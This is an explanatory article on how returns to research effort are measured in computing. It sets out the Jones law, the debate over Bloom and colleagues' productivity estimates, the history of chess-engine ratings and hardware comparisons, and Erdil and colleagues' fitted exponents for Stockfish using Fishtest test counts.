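# Returns to research effort in chess programs, SAT solvers and linear programming

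## What returns to effort means and how it is measured

Returns to research effort are the amount of technical progress that a field gains from additional research. Economists have estimated them for crops, computer chips and whole economies, but in each case it was hard to measure how much the technology had improved, and harder to measure how much work went into it. Improvement is easier to measure in three branches of computing. Chess programs choose moves by searching ahead through possible continuations. Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) take a logical formula and look for an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes the formula true, or prove that none exists. Solvers for linear programming (LP) find the best value of a linear objective, such as the lowest cost of a delivery plan, under linear constraints. If some of the variables must be whole numbers, the problem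 is called mixed-integer programming (MIP).

Programmers have worked on chess, SAT solving and linear programming for decades, the tasks have stayed the same, and many of the old programs still run. A researcher can therefore run an old solver and a current one on the same problems and the same computer, and compare their times without faster hardware affecting the result. SAT solving also has regular contests on fixed hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an early survey of such records, reports that the 2007 contest alone produced 78,507 timings.

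### The efficiency factor

The efficiency factor, A, is the amount of computing an older program needs to reach a result divided by the amount a newer one needs to reach the same result. If the old solver takes 100 seconds on a problem and the new one takes 5 on the same machine, A is 20. In chess the result is a level of play, usually measured on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. A is then the largest factor by which the newer program's computing time can be cut while it still plays as well as the older one.

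A single number can't show how much the gain from a new method depends on the problems tested. The method may save a factor of two on small problems and a factor of a thousand on large ones, and tricks that work on a narrow set of test problems may not help on a broader set. The choice of which fields to study is also biased. Grace cautions that people notice algorithms that have improved quickly, and that developers push hardest on whatever they can measure, so figures from well-measured fields probably overstate progress on qualities that nobody measures. Grace therefore gives more weight to contests planned in advance than to surveys whose problems were chosen afterwards.

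### The Jones law of motion

The usual way to connect progress with effort is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software as well. It reads:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = theta · A^(-beta) · I^lambda

The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency, A, so a value of 0.2 means A is growing by about 20 percent a year. I is research effort, measured by whatever input the analyst counts, such as researchers, authors of papers or tests run. Theta is a constant that sets the overall pace of growth.

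Lambda is the exponent that relates research effort to the rate of progress at a given moment. If lambda is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work, and if it is 0, adding researchers makes no difference. Beta is the exponent that relates a program's efficiency to the difficulty of the next proportional gain. If beta is 1, a program that is ten times as efficient takes ten times as long to improve by another one percent at the same effort. If beta is 0, improvement never gets harder.

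The equation has an exact solution for any positive beta. Multiplying both sides by A^beta moves everything about efficiency to the left:

A^(beta − 1) · dA/dt = theta · I^lambda

The left side is now the rate of change of A^beta, divided by beta. Integrating from a start date t1 to an end date t2 gives:

A(t2)^beta − A(t1)^beta = beta · theta · ∫ I^lambda dt

So A^beta rises in proportion to accumulated I^lambda.

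If beta is 0.5, A^beta is the square root of A, and with constant effort it rises by the same amount in every period. In suitable units the square root runs 1, 2, 3, 4, and A runs 1, 4, 9, 16. Efficiency rises by 300 percent in the first step, 125 percent in the second, 78 percent in the third and only 21 percent in the tenth. Beta stays the same throughout and growth never reaches zero, though someone who looked only at the percentages might well conclude that the field was running out of ideas. Each doubling of A takes 2^beta times as much accumulated effort as the one before, here about 1.4 times, so with constant effort it takes about 1.4 times as long.

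Now let effort grow exponentially at a rate g. After a while accumulated I^lambda grows at the rate lambda · g. A^beta grows in step with it, which means that A itself grows at (lambda/beta) · g. The ratio lambda/beta is r, the returns to effort. A settles at r times the growth rate of effort because departures correct themselves: when A grows faster than that, the drag from A^(-beta) builds up more quickly than the push from I^lambda and growth slows, and when A grows more slowly the push gains on the drag. With r at 2, effort that grows by 5 percent a year eventually brings efficiency gains of 10 percent a year. A permanent doubling of effort eventually multiplies A by 2 to the power r. (Some growth models treat r = 1 as a threshold, since in them progress feeds back into effort.)

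A can take a long time to settle. The influence of its starting point fades at the rate lambda · g, so with lambda at 0.5 and effort growing by 10 percent a year, it halves about every 14 years, and many records are not much longer than that. The naive estimate of r, which divides the average growth of efficiency by the average growth of effort, is exact once A has settled. Erdil and colleagues proved that it is also close before A settles if effort keeps rising and lambda is large. With a small lambda it can be far off, and for the chess program Stockfish it was almost three times as high as their fitted value.

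### Stable exponent, exhaustion, burst

The series 1, 4, 9, 16 can show the difference between three patterns that might appear in a field's record. The numbers below are invented, and effort is constant throughout.

| Pattern | A in periods 4 to 7 | Gain in the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Stable exponent | 16, 25, 36, 49 | 36% |
| Exhaustion | 16, 18, 18.5, 18.6 | 0.5% |
| Burst | 16, 64, 81, 100 | 23% |

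A field has a stable exponent if the same lambda and beta describe it before and after a change in its effort or methods. To test this, an analyst fits the exponents to the early part of the record, uses them with the actual later effort to predict later efficiency, and compares the prediction with the measured efficiency. The test requires dated series for both efficiency and effort, and a real change in effort or method between the two parts of the record. A lasting gap between prediction and measurement shows that the exponents are not stable. Agreement over years when little changed is only weak confirmation, because almost any smooth curve would have passed the same test.

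To establish exhaustion, gains must fall towards zero while effort holds steady or rises, and they must fall faster than the earlier exponents predict. Falling percentage gains are not enough, since constant effort produces them whenever beta is positive. Confirming exhaustion also requires effort data for the same years, because progress slows when people leave a field. The test problems must still be hard enough to leave room for improvement. If harder problems bring back the old rate of gain, the test set was limiting the measured progress. The scale matters too, because, as Grace observed, progress that slows on one measure speeds up on some other. When a chess program's speed doubles repeatedly, its Elo rises in roughly even steps while the number of positions it examines grows exponentially. A steady yearly gain in Elo from better software therefore amounts to steady exponential growth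 in A, so the same history can look quite different on a chart of Elo than on a chart of A.

In a burst, a new method brings a large gain in a short time without a matching rise in effort. Dates matter more here than long averages, because one measurement per decade cannot distinguish a burst from ten years of steady gains. The best evidence is a comparison, on one machine, of the last program without the new method and the first program with it, along with data showing that effort stayed level. A jump is informative even without effort data. Grace reasoned that the number of people working on a problem usually stays roughly the same over a few years, so jumpy progress probably has some other cause. A rise in effort just beforehand would count against a burst, as would long preparation in a neighbouring field whose researchers nobody counted.

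A burst of progress can leave the exponent unchanged. In the last row of the table, beta is still 0.5 after the jump, but growth resumes at 27 percent instead of 44 percent because the program is now higher on the same curve. If growth after a real burst continues at its old percentage or better, the new method has probably made further improvements possible in addition to its own. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues accounted for bursts by letting efficiency make rare upward jumps on top of its ordinary small fluctuations, so that one large jump would not distort the exponents for the rest of the record.

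### Why steady growth hides the exponents

Taking logarithms of the Jones law turns it into something that an analyst can estimate by ordinary regression:

log(growth rate of A) = log(theta) − beta · log(A) + lambda · log(I)

With three unknowns, even a noise-free record needs at least four measurements of A. The larger obstacle is that log(A) and log(I) must vary independently. If efficiency and effort both grow at constant rates, both logarithms are linear in time, and every pair of exponents with the right ratio fits perfectly.

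Suppose that effort grows by 10 percent a year and efficiency by 20 percent, so that r is 2. A lambda of 1 with a beta of 0.5 fits this history, and so does a lambda of 0.2 with a beta of 0.1. But the two pairs imply different efficiency growth if the growth of effort changes. If effort suddenly doubles, efficiency growth rises from 20 to 40 percent under the first pair and to about 23 percent under the second. If effort stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency takes 10 years to halve under the first pair and 50 years under the second. A good estimate of r can therefore leave us knowing almost nothing about how fast efficiency will grow over the next decade.

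Real series are never perfectly steady, and Erdil and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for how much of the data helps to separate the two exponents. If the correlation between log(A) and log(I) is rho, the effective number of observations is (1 − rho²) times the actual number. The effective sample is a quarter smaller than the actual one when rho is 0.5, and about 98 percent smaller when rho is 0.99.

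For this reason, a short record in which effort swings widely can be more useful than a long one in which it grows smoothly. If effort halves for a year or two, A hardly has time to change, so beta has little effect and the change in the growth rate depends almost entirely on lambda. Stockfish is the case in which Erdil and colleagues got usable values for both exponents, because its testing effort was much less closely correlated with its efficiency than research was with productivity in the American data.

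Swings in effort can also mislead. Many programmers may join a field because a breakthrough looks near, and the analyst then credits them with progress that was coming anyway. The standard remedy in economics is to find an outside influence that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish but did not find one they trusted.

### Bloom and colleagues, and their critics

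Erdil and colleagues credit the term "returns to research effort" to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure such returns across an economy. The 2017 working paper of the same title defines research effort as spending on research and development divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by that effort. By its estimates, US research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

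Beta is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which output grows, so these falls alone do not measure it. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year, which gives a beta of only 0.2, or an r of 5. Research productivity in chips fell steeply because research effort there grew so fast. For the economy as a whole, productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year and research productivity fell by about 5 percent, which gives a beta above 3. Erdil and colleagues report that the published article puts beta for the US economy at 3.1, and hence r at about 0.32, which means that a permanent doubling of research effort would eventually raise American productivity by about a quarter.

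All of this assumes that lambda is 1. Bloom and colleagues argued that wages already give less weight to less talented recruits, that duplication should matter less when effort grows gradually, and that the literature had no agreed alternative value. With steady growth, the assumption does not affect r, but it determines beta. A lambda of 0.5 would halve beta and fit equally well.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues pointed out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that measured research productivity depends on how an idea is defined. If each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, it rose 64,197-fold. This is a serious objection to the slogan that ideas are getting harder to find, but a weaker one to the Jones law, which covers both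 definitions. With lambda at 1, productivity is constant in percentage terms when beta = 0 and constant in fixed amounts when beta = 1. An estimate of 0.2 lies between the two, so productivity falls in percentage terms and rises in fixed amounts, as Guzey and colleagues found.

The choice of input is a bigger problem. The working paper tests different ways of counting chip research. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives an 8-fold fall in research productivity, while counting only the processor makers Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold fall. Productivity falls under every choice tested, but the size of r varies widely. With density growing by 35 percent a year, the implied r is about 7.3 on the first count and about 2.6 on the second. Guzey and colleagues call the chip result "simply not robust".

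Erdil and colleagues tested the more basic question of whether the American series shows any effect of research effort on productivity. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, grew by 1.41 percent a year while effort grew by 5.15 percent. The naive estimate of r is therefore 0.27, close to their fitted value of 0.245. But the two series have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly figures are equivalent to only about 3 for estimating the exponents separately. The estimates were 1.33 for lambda (standard error 0.82) and 5.42 for beta (standard error 2.51). Erdil and colleagues could not reject a lambda of zero (p = 0.13), meaning that if effort had no influence, chance would still produce evidence at least this strong about 13 percent of the time.

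This result undermines the precise figure for r, since any series that grew steadily by about 5 percent a year over the same decades would have given much the same value, whether or not it had anything to do with productivity. It is not evidence that research is useless, because a test with so little independent variation would miss a fairly large effect.

Estimates of returns in software also depend on how research input is measured. For chess, an analyst could count the people who work on the leading programs or all researchers worldwide who work on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, because it starts from a lower base, and so it gives a lower r for the same progress. Both counts leave out the growing amount of computing that programmers use to run their experiments. Grace noted that input is hard to measure even for a project with a single owner,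 because it is unclear how much time the owner spends on it and how much of the insight comes from a wider community. Erdil and colleagues suggest that researchers should not rely on an input measure unless it at least allows them to reject a lambda of zero, and add that in practice often no available measure passes this test. They could not run the test for SAT and linear programming because they had only one long-run average of efficiency growth for each.

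## Chess programs from the 1960s to 2013

Chess has the longest record of the three fields. Alex Bernstein's program played full games on an IBM 704 mainframe in 1957, and in 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Testers rate programs from both eras on the Elo scale, which is also used for human players.

If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player who is D points ahead on this scale can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game. A program rated 2,200 should therefore score about 76 out of 100 in 100 games against one rated 2,000. With a lead of only 60 rating points, it should score 58 or 59. Small improvements therefore take hundreds or thousands of games to measure. Very large gaps do too, because the weaker program hardly ever scores.

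### Search, pruning and evaluation

A chess program searches a tree of possible continuations that grows exponentially with depth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) illustrates this with an example in which each side has 10 moves to choose from, giving 10,000 positions after four moves and 1,000,000 after six. At the end of each line, a program of this era scored the position with a formula that its author had written by hand, which added up the values of the pieces and adjusted the total for factors such as king safety. The program then worked back up the tree, assuming that each side would pick its best move.

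Alpha-beta pruning shrinks the tree of moves that a program has to search, without ever changing the move it finally chooses. Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game even, and then sees that a second move loses a knight to a particular reply. It can drop the second move without checking other replies, because one strong reply is enough to reject it. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so without pruning each extra level of search multiplies the work by about 35. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning reduces that factor to about 6, the square root of 35. According to Grace, David Levy and Monty Newborn also concluded in 1991 that a program needs to run six times as fast to search one level deeper.

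Later programs took more risks by searching unpromising moves less deeply or skipping them. Robert Hyatt, posting as bob in *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, compared a 1995–96 version of his program Crafty with one about fifteen years newer, using the same computer and position. Both examined about 4 million positions a second. The old version reached a depth of 12 levels in 6.4 seconds, and the new one reached 19 levels in 9.6 seconds. Hyatt warned that the levels are not equivalent, because the new version leaves out much more at each one. Most of the gain in this period came from better choices about which positions to examine, so counts of positions per second don't measure it.

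### Ratings from 1960 to 2013

Grace's survey estimates that the best programs gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, with hardware responsible for roughly half. The main source is the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard computers. The top rating on the list rose fairly smoothly by 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. An older chart by L. Stephen Coles shows about 40 points a year from 1960 to the early 1990s, and Thompson and colleagues calculate 37.6 points a year from games played between 1957 and 2019. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no sudden jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth about four years.

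That jump came with Rybka, a program by Vasik Rajlich. On the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which kept the hardware equivalent throughout, the top rating jumped twice, in 2006 and 2008, both times with a new version of Rybka. Twelve other times, the program at the top of the list changed but the top rating hardly moved. The top rating on the Swedish list rose even more in 2008, from 2,935 to 3,238, but its testers had switched to faster computers at the same time. The new hardware raised the average program by 120 points, which leaves about 180 for Rybka. That equals about seven years of software progress if software had been adding 25 points a year.

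Rybka is the best candidate for a burst in the chess record before 2013, because its gain was large and also appeared on constant hardware. It is unknown whether effort stayed level. A commercial author can work in private for years and release all the improvements at once, so the ratings would show a jump even though the program had improved gradually.

Top ratings hardly moved between 2008 and 2013, when Grace's survey appeared, but the rating lists were too unreliable to show whether progress had stopped. On a third list, the Chess Engines Grand Tournament, all the leading programs fell by about 200 points at once in 2012, although none of them had become weaker, and a member of the CCRL project attributed the late jumps in its ratings to experiments with the rating method. Comparing programs within a single edition of a list is safer. In the 2013 CCRL edition, Rybka 4.1 was 210 points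 above the 2006 version, Rybka 1.1, and the leading program, Komodo, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1 on the same number of processors. Komodo's lead amounts to about 37 points a year from software alone, more than the 25 that Grace's figures imply for the long run, though most of the gain came in one jump. On the Swedish list, the plateau ended in 2014, when a newer version of Komodo raised the top rating to 3,295.

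### What faster hardware was worth

In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine BELLE at Bell Laboratories, tried to isolate the effect of speed by playing versions of BELLE against each other that differed only in how many levels they searched. In one series of 20 games, the version that searched three levels scored 4 points against the version that searched four, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 Elo. With so few games, the gap in any one pairing is uncertain by around 100 points. Across all the pairings, each extra level added about 200 Elo at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Since each extra level takes six times as much computing, 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling of speed.

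Levy and Newborn compared the ratings of the best programs between 1978 and 1989 with the extra depth that faster computers had given them, and thought they had found the same gain of 200 points per level. Grace objects that this would mean better software added nothing to the ratings in those eleven years. It would also contradict BELLE's results, because by then most of the programs were above 2,000 Elo, where an extra level should have added fewer points.

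In 2008, the Swedish list's testers doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of processor cores and moved from 32-bit to 64-bit software, and the average program gained 120 points. Using comparisons between versions of Rybka, Grace attributes 30 to 60 points to each doubling of the cores and about 30 to the 64-bit software, which leaves between 0 and 30 for the doubled speed. Folklore in chess forums attributed 60 points to doubling the speed and 40 to each doubling of the processors, for a total of 140 before any gain from 64-bit software, somewhat more than the testers measured.

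The folklore is close to what the Deep Blue team assumed when it planned its hardware. Thompson and colleagues quote the team's estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. If computers double in speed every two years, this gives 30 points a year, so Grace's estimate that hardware contributed about half is reasonable.

Thompson and colleagues themselves credit computing power with far more. In their data, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and computing power accounts for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. But computers and software improved together over those six decades, so some of the gain attributed to computing power may have come from better programs. The same problem made it impossible to separate the exponents in the American productivity data. Tests that run one program at different speeds avoid this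 problem, so they are better evidence of how much hardware contributed.

### From Elo to efficiency

To convert a gain in Elo into an efficiency factor, A, an analyst must estimate how much extra computing would have produced the same gain. Suppose that software added 25 Elo a year. At 60 Elo per doubling of computing, this equals 25/60 of a doubling, so A grows by a factor of 2^(25/60), or about 1.33, each year. At 99 Elo per doubling, close to the hundred points that Newborn proposed as a rule of thumb, A grows by a factor of about 1.19 each year. Over 40 years, A grows by a factor of about 104,000 under the first conversion and about 1,100 under the second. The naive estimate of r, measured with continuous growth rates, is 1.65 times as high under the first conversion as under the second, regardless of how effort changed.

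No single conversion is right for all levels of play. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, repeatedly halved the computing available to Stockfish 8, a 2016 version that still used a hand-written evaluation. At each step the slower version played the faster one, over 100 games at first and up to 1,000 later. The results of single steps are noisy, so the table averages them in groups of four. Its last column shows what 25 Elo a year would mean at each level.

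| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving | Yearly growth of A at 25 Elo a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 Elo | 2.04 times |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 Elo | 1.19 times |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 Elo | 1.08 times |

The shape of this curve also depends on the program. Houdini 3, a rival from 2013, still gained 70 Elo from doubling its search at about 4 million positions a move, whereas Stockfish 8's gain had fallen below 70 at about 1 million. Matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Stockfish 13 was 631 Elo ahead of Stockfish 3 in the Stockfish team's own matches, but 379 ahead on the CCRL rating list, where each version meets many opponents.

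### Old programs on new computers, and new programs on old ones

Part of the improvement in chess programs may be adaptation to bigger computers. A programmer who tests on a fast machine will favour methods that work well there, even if they do little for a slow one. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano proposed an experiment to measure this, with prizes of up to $10,000. Two programs from very different years, each among the best of its time, play two matches. In the first, the old program runs on old hardware, and the tester finds how little computing the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on new hardware, and the tester finds how much computing the old program needs to compete.

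The first ratio measures progress on the task the old program was built for, and the second also includes whatever the new program gained by being suited to larger machines. If the first were 100 and the second 10,000, most of the apparent progress at modern levels of play would depend on modern hardware. Christiano wanted testers to match the old machine's memory, and to leave out opening books and tables of solved endgames if making them took more computing than the old program's author could have had available. He also noted that the first ratio will be too low if people have stopped trying to improve chess programs for small computers.

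Hyatt ran the nearest earlier test. He played Crafty 10.18, the version from 1995–96, and Crafty 23.4 against the same opponents on one modern cluster, with 30,000 games for each version in each of two runs. The new version was about 360 Elo stronger, a gain of roughly 24 a year, which is close to the 25 in Grace's account. Hyatt estimated that computers had become about 1,500 times faster, or between ten and eleven doublings, and concluded that hardware had improved his program more than software had. At 60 Elo per doubling, faster hardware would have added about 630 points. Another participant, posting as Don, thought the same result favoured software.

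Crafty was never as strong as the best commercial programs of the later years, so its author's gains are weak evidence about the whole field. In *Hardware vs Software*, another forum thread, one participant put Fritz 5, a leading program of 1998, 622 Elo below Rybka on equal modern hardware, and compared this gap with an estimated gain of 600 points from ten years of faster computers. An opponent rejected the 622 figure because it came from old ratings, and demanded a direct match.

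*Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) reports that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo, on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue had needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. The 2021 follow-up used measured speeds of Stockfish on old computers instead of general speed ratings, and moved the date to 1997. Ordinary desktop programs reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so better software was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. The 2020 result probably overestimated Stockfish's strength on old computers, because that experiment kept the memory constant, whereas the follow-up limited it. Christiano compared these results with Fritz's victory in the 1995 world championship and concluded that Stockfish 8 could have won it with about a fiftieth of the computing power Fritz used. That is an efficiency gain of about 20 percent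 a year over 21 years.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) tested the opposite case by matching Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s that still runs on current systems, against Stockfish 13. Stockfish won all of the first 1,000 games, so the gap was too large to measure with that many games. In a longer run of 1,911 games on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put the gap at 941 Elo, give or take 63. Subtracting this from Stockfish's rating of 3,630 gives Rebel 2,689 on the new machine, 274 points more than its rating on a 1994 Pentium. Hardware alone therefore accounted for 23 percent of the 1,215-point difference between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the new machine, and hippke attributed the other 77 percent to algorithms.

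In that split, software's share includes the gains that require both the new program and the new computer. Rebel gained 274 points from about 200 times as much computing. Stockfish 8 lost 325 points when hippke slowed it by a factor of 128, and 500 points at a factor of 256. So the newer program gains more from faster hardware, as Christiano suspected. Using Stockfish 8's losses instead of Rebel's gain would put hardware's share of the 1,215 points between 27 and 41 percent.

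Stockfish 13 running about 800 times slower played as well as Rebel at full modern speed. Over 25 years, this means A grew by about 31 percent a year at Rebel's level of play. The difference between this factor of 800 and Christiano's 50 is not a reliable measure of adaptation, because the two figures come from different pairs of programs, and Stockfish 13 also evaluates positions with NNUE, a small neural network that Stockfish 8 lacked.

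Nobody carried out the second half of Christiano's design over this span, which would have meant giving Rebel enough computing to match Stockfish 13 at full speed. Rebel gained about 36 Elo per doubling between the Pentium and the modern machine. If that rate continued, it would need 26 more doublings, or tens of millions of times as much computing, and more still if its curve flattened further. hippke did make this measurement for a shorter span, and found that Stockfish 3 (2013) needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13 (2021). So A for chess programs since the 1990s may be 50, 800 or many millions, depending on the level of play at which one measures it.

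### Research effort before 2013

There seems to be no continuous record of research effort on chess programs before 2013. Christiano offered a separate prize of $100 to $1,000 for a plausible estimate of total investment in chess programs over time, which suggests that he knew of none.

The surviving record of effort on chess programs consists mostly of programmers' names. Of the 25 programs that won the Dutch open computer championship from 1981 to 2005, 23 had one or two credited authors. Frans Morsch, Ed Schröder and Johan de Koning won repeatedly. Apart from a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the largest credited group had three members. Many of the leading programs were commercial, and their source code was private. Hours worked cannot be determined from names or from the number of releases. Hyatt recalled that for part of 1995 he released a new version of Crafty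 almost daily, and that many of the changes did not make it a stronger player.

Deep Blue was exceptional in scale. A timeline in the blog post *Chess* shows the project and its predecessors going from 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, a doubling every year. Much of that work went into designing chips that could only play chess. An analysis that separates software from hardware would count the chip designers' labour as research effort, but most of the result would appear as faster hardware and none as a higher A.

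Authors also got more and more help from others. Robert Houdart, who developed Houdini alone, told an interviewer in 2013 that two decades earlier an author had to invent every part of a program. He credited the open-source programs Stockfish and IPPOLIT with much of Houdini's strength, and supporters sent him positions that it had played badly and donated computers for testing. Grace looked for a general acceleration from published source code and did not find one. Ratings rose steadily for decades, jumped in 2008 and then levelled off. Without data on effort, though, it is impossible to say how much slower progress would have been if every author had kept working alone.

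If the number of authors per leading program measured effort, effort was nearly flat while A grew by perhaps 19 to 33 percent a year. Under the Jones law, steady percentage growth from constant effort means that beta is 0, so the naive estimate of r would have no finite value. More likely, the count omits the inputs that were growing, such as the number of competing authors, the ideas they could copy and the computers on which they tested. Hyatt's comparison of two versions of Crafty used 120,000 games, more than any author could have run in BELLE's time.

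## Stockfish since 2013, with its tests counted

At least one chess program, Stockfish, has a record of research effort starting in 2013. Stockfish is free and open-source, and its developers test their changes on Fishtest, a server that sends games to volunteers' computers and publishes the results. A researcher can count these tests to measure effort and use matches between old and new versions to measure progress.

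### How a change gets into Stockfish

A developer submits a changed copy of the source code to Fishtest. The change might be a new rule for skipping unpromising moves, or only a different number in an old rule. Volunteers' computers run Fishtest's worker program, which plays the changed version against the current one. The games come in pairs that start from the same opening with the colours reversed. According to Stockfish's *Running the worker*, machines with more than 32 cores do not play the fastest games, and machines with less than 4 gigabytes of memory do not play the slower ones.

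In the first test, each side has 10 seconds for the whole game plus 0.1 seconds per move. A change that passes goes to a second test with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* prescribes the same two stages for a new neural network.

Neither test has a fixed number of games. The server compares two hypotheses, for example that the change adds nothing and that it adds 2 points on a version of the Elo scale adjusted for how much results vary. As games come in, it calculates how many times more probable the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The natural logarithm of that ratio starts at 0. The change passes if the logarithm reaches 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. A logarithm of 2.94 means a ratio of 19, which keeps the risk of passing a useless change, or failing a useful one, at about 5 percent. The hypotheses don't specify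 some quantities, such as how often games end in a draw, and Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the server uses the values that best fit the results.

Tests of clear improvements and clear mistakes finish quickly, but tests of very small improvements need many games. One change from May 2025, reported in the forum thread *Stockfish*, passed the short test after 31,648 games and the long one after 177,720. In the long test, the modified program won 45,524 games, lost 44,920 and drew the rest, an advantage of 1.2 Elo. Making the program 0.8 percent faster would have gained about as much.

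For Stockfish 15, released in 2022, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200, or about one in 65. Changes that get lucky in testing are more likely to be accepted, so adding up the measured gains of the accepted changes would exaggerate progress. The team therefore also plays the current version against an older release in matches of tens of thousands of games. Erdil and colleagues took their Elo figures from these matches.

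### NNUE and the jump of 2020

Stockfish used a hand-written evaluation until 2020. By then, programs that learned to judge positions had become serious rivals. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish 8 in a match. Its neural network was large and ran on specialised chips. Volunteers rebuilt the method as an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero, which plays best on a graphics processor. Stockfish kept improving without a network, and in January 2020 its team estimated that version 11 was 150 Elo stronger than version 8.

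The network that Stockfish eventually adopted came from shogi, or Japanese chess. Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* credits Yu Nasu with introducing NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed, in 2018. Shogi programmers combined it with a search based on Stockfish's, and Hisayori Noda then built a chess version. The inputs record which pieces stand on which squares, and a move changes only a few of them, so the program can adjust the sums in the network's first layer instead of recalculating them. When testers switched this shortcut off in a 2023 version, the program examined 46 percent fewer positions per second and lost 68 Elo, according to *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project.

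Stockfish's developers merged NNUE into the main program on 6 August 2020 and kept the alpha-beta search. The table shows a tournament from *Useful data* in which the releases played each other at 5 seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move. The table's last column shows how much Elo a 20 percent difference in thinking time is worth.

| Release | Elo above Stockfish 7 | Value of 20% in time |
|---|---|---|
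| Stockfish 7 | 0 | 38 |
| Stockfish 8 | 96 | 40 |
| Stockfish 9 | 142 | 39 |
| Stockfish 10 | 200 | 38 |
| Stockfish 11 | 231 | 41 |
| Stockfish 12 (first with NNUE) | 406 | 38 |
| Stockfish 13 | 477 | 28 |
| Stockfish 14 | 553 | 28 |
| Stockfish 15 | 628 | 25 |

Stockfish 12 gained 174 Elo over its predecessor, almost twice as much as any of the four releases before it. With two other sets of openings, the gains were 174 and 217. Stockfish 12 also contained several months of other work, but Chess Programming Wiki describes a chart of the project's own matches in August 2020 that rises steeply right after the merge.

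Nearly all of the gain seems to have come from better judgement of positions rather than from a smaller search tree. In a single search from the starting position to a nominal depth of 49 levels, the last version with the hand-written formula examined 23.5 billion positions and Stockfish 12 examined 21.1 billion, only about 10% fewer.

This appears as a burst in Stockfish's own record, because its strength rose within weeks by as much as it had in the previous three years. But people outside Fishtest had been preparing it for at least two years, first in shogi, where the network's design comes from, and then in Noda's version. The counts of Stockfish tests include none of that work. Leela, a program built on AlphaZero's method, contributed slightly later, and Stockfish now learns much of its evaluation from it. Leela's team supplied billions of positions for training the network in Stockfish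 14, according to Chess Programming Wiki, and the Stockfish team used more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela for Stockfish 18.

### The estimate by Erdil and colleagues

To fit the Jones law, Erdil and colleagues converted Elo gains into efficiency with the formula

A = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

so that about 99 Elo count as a doubling. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended the constant. It matches a measurement in *Useful data*, where making the program 1 percent faster was worth 1.43 Elo in 60-second games. For effort, they took the number of tests that Fishtest completed per day, averaged over the previous 30 days. The data, retrieved in July 2023, contain 255 measurements of efficiency.

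To allow for jumps like the one in 2020, the fitted model adds chance:

A(t2)^beta − A(t1)^beta = steady part + random part

The steady part is proportional to accumulated I^lambda, as in the plain Jones law. The random part follows a stable distribution, from a family that includes the bell curve but also allows rare, very large steps, which the model skews upwards. The spread of the random part also grows with accumulated effort, so a month with more effort is treated as a longer month.

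The best fit has a lambda of 0.392 (standard error 0.079) and a beta of 0.476 (standard error 0.066). Their ratio, r, is 0.825 (standard error 0.15). If these values are right, doubling the number of tests per day immediately makes efficiency grow 31 percent faster, and each doubling of efficiency slows further growth by 28 percent. A permanent doubling of effort would eventually multiply efficiency by 1.77.

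Erdil and colleagues tested whether effort matters by comparing this model with one in which lambda is 0. They could reject a lambda of 0 with the Stockfish data (p = 0.004), but not with the American productivity data. They then fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the measurements and compared how well each predicted the rest. The model with effort had a log-likelihood 2.79 nats higher, meaning it gave the later measurements about 16 times the probability that the other model did. This is evidence that effort matters, but it is not much for a set of about 50 measurements, and Erdil and colleagues thought that a different specification could overturn the result.

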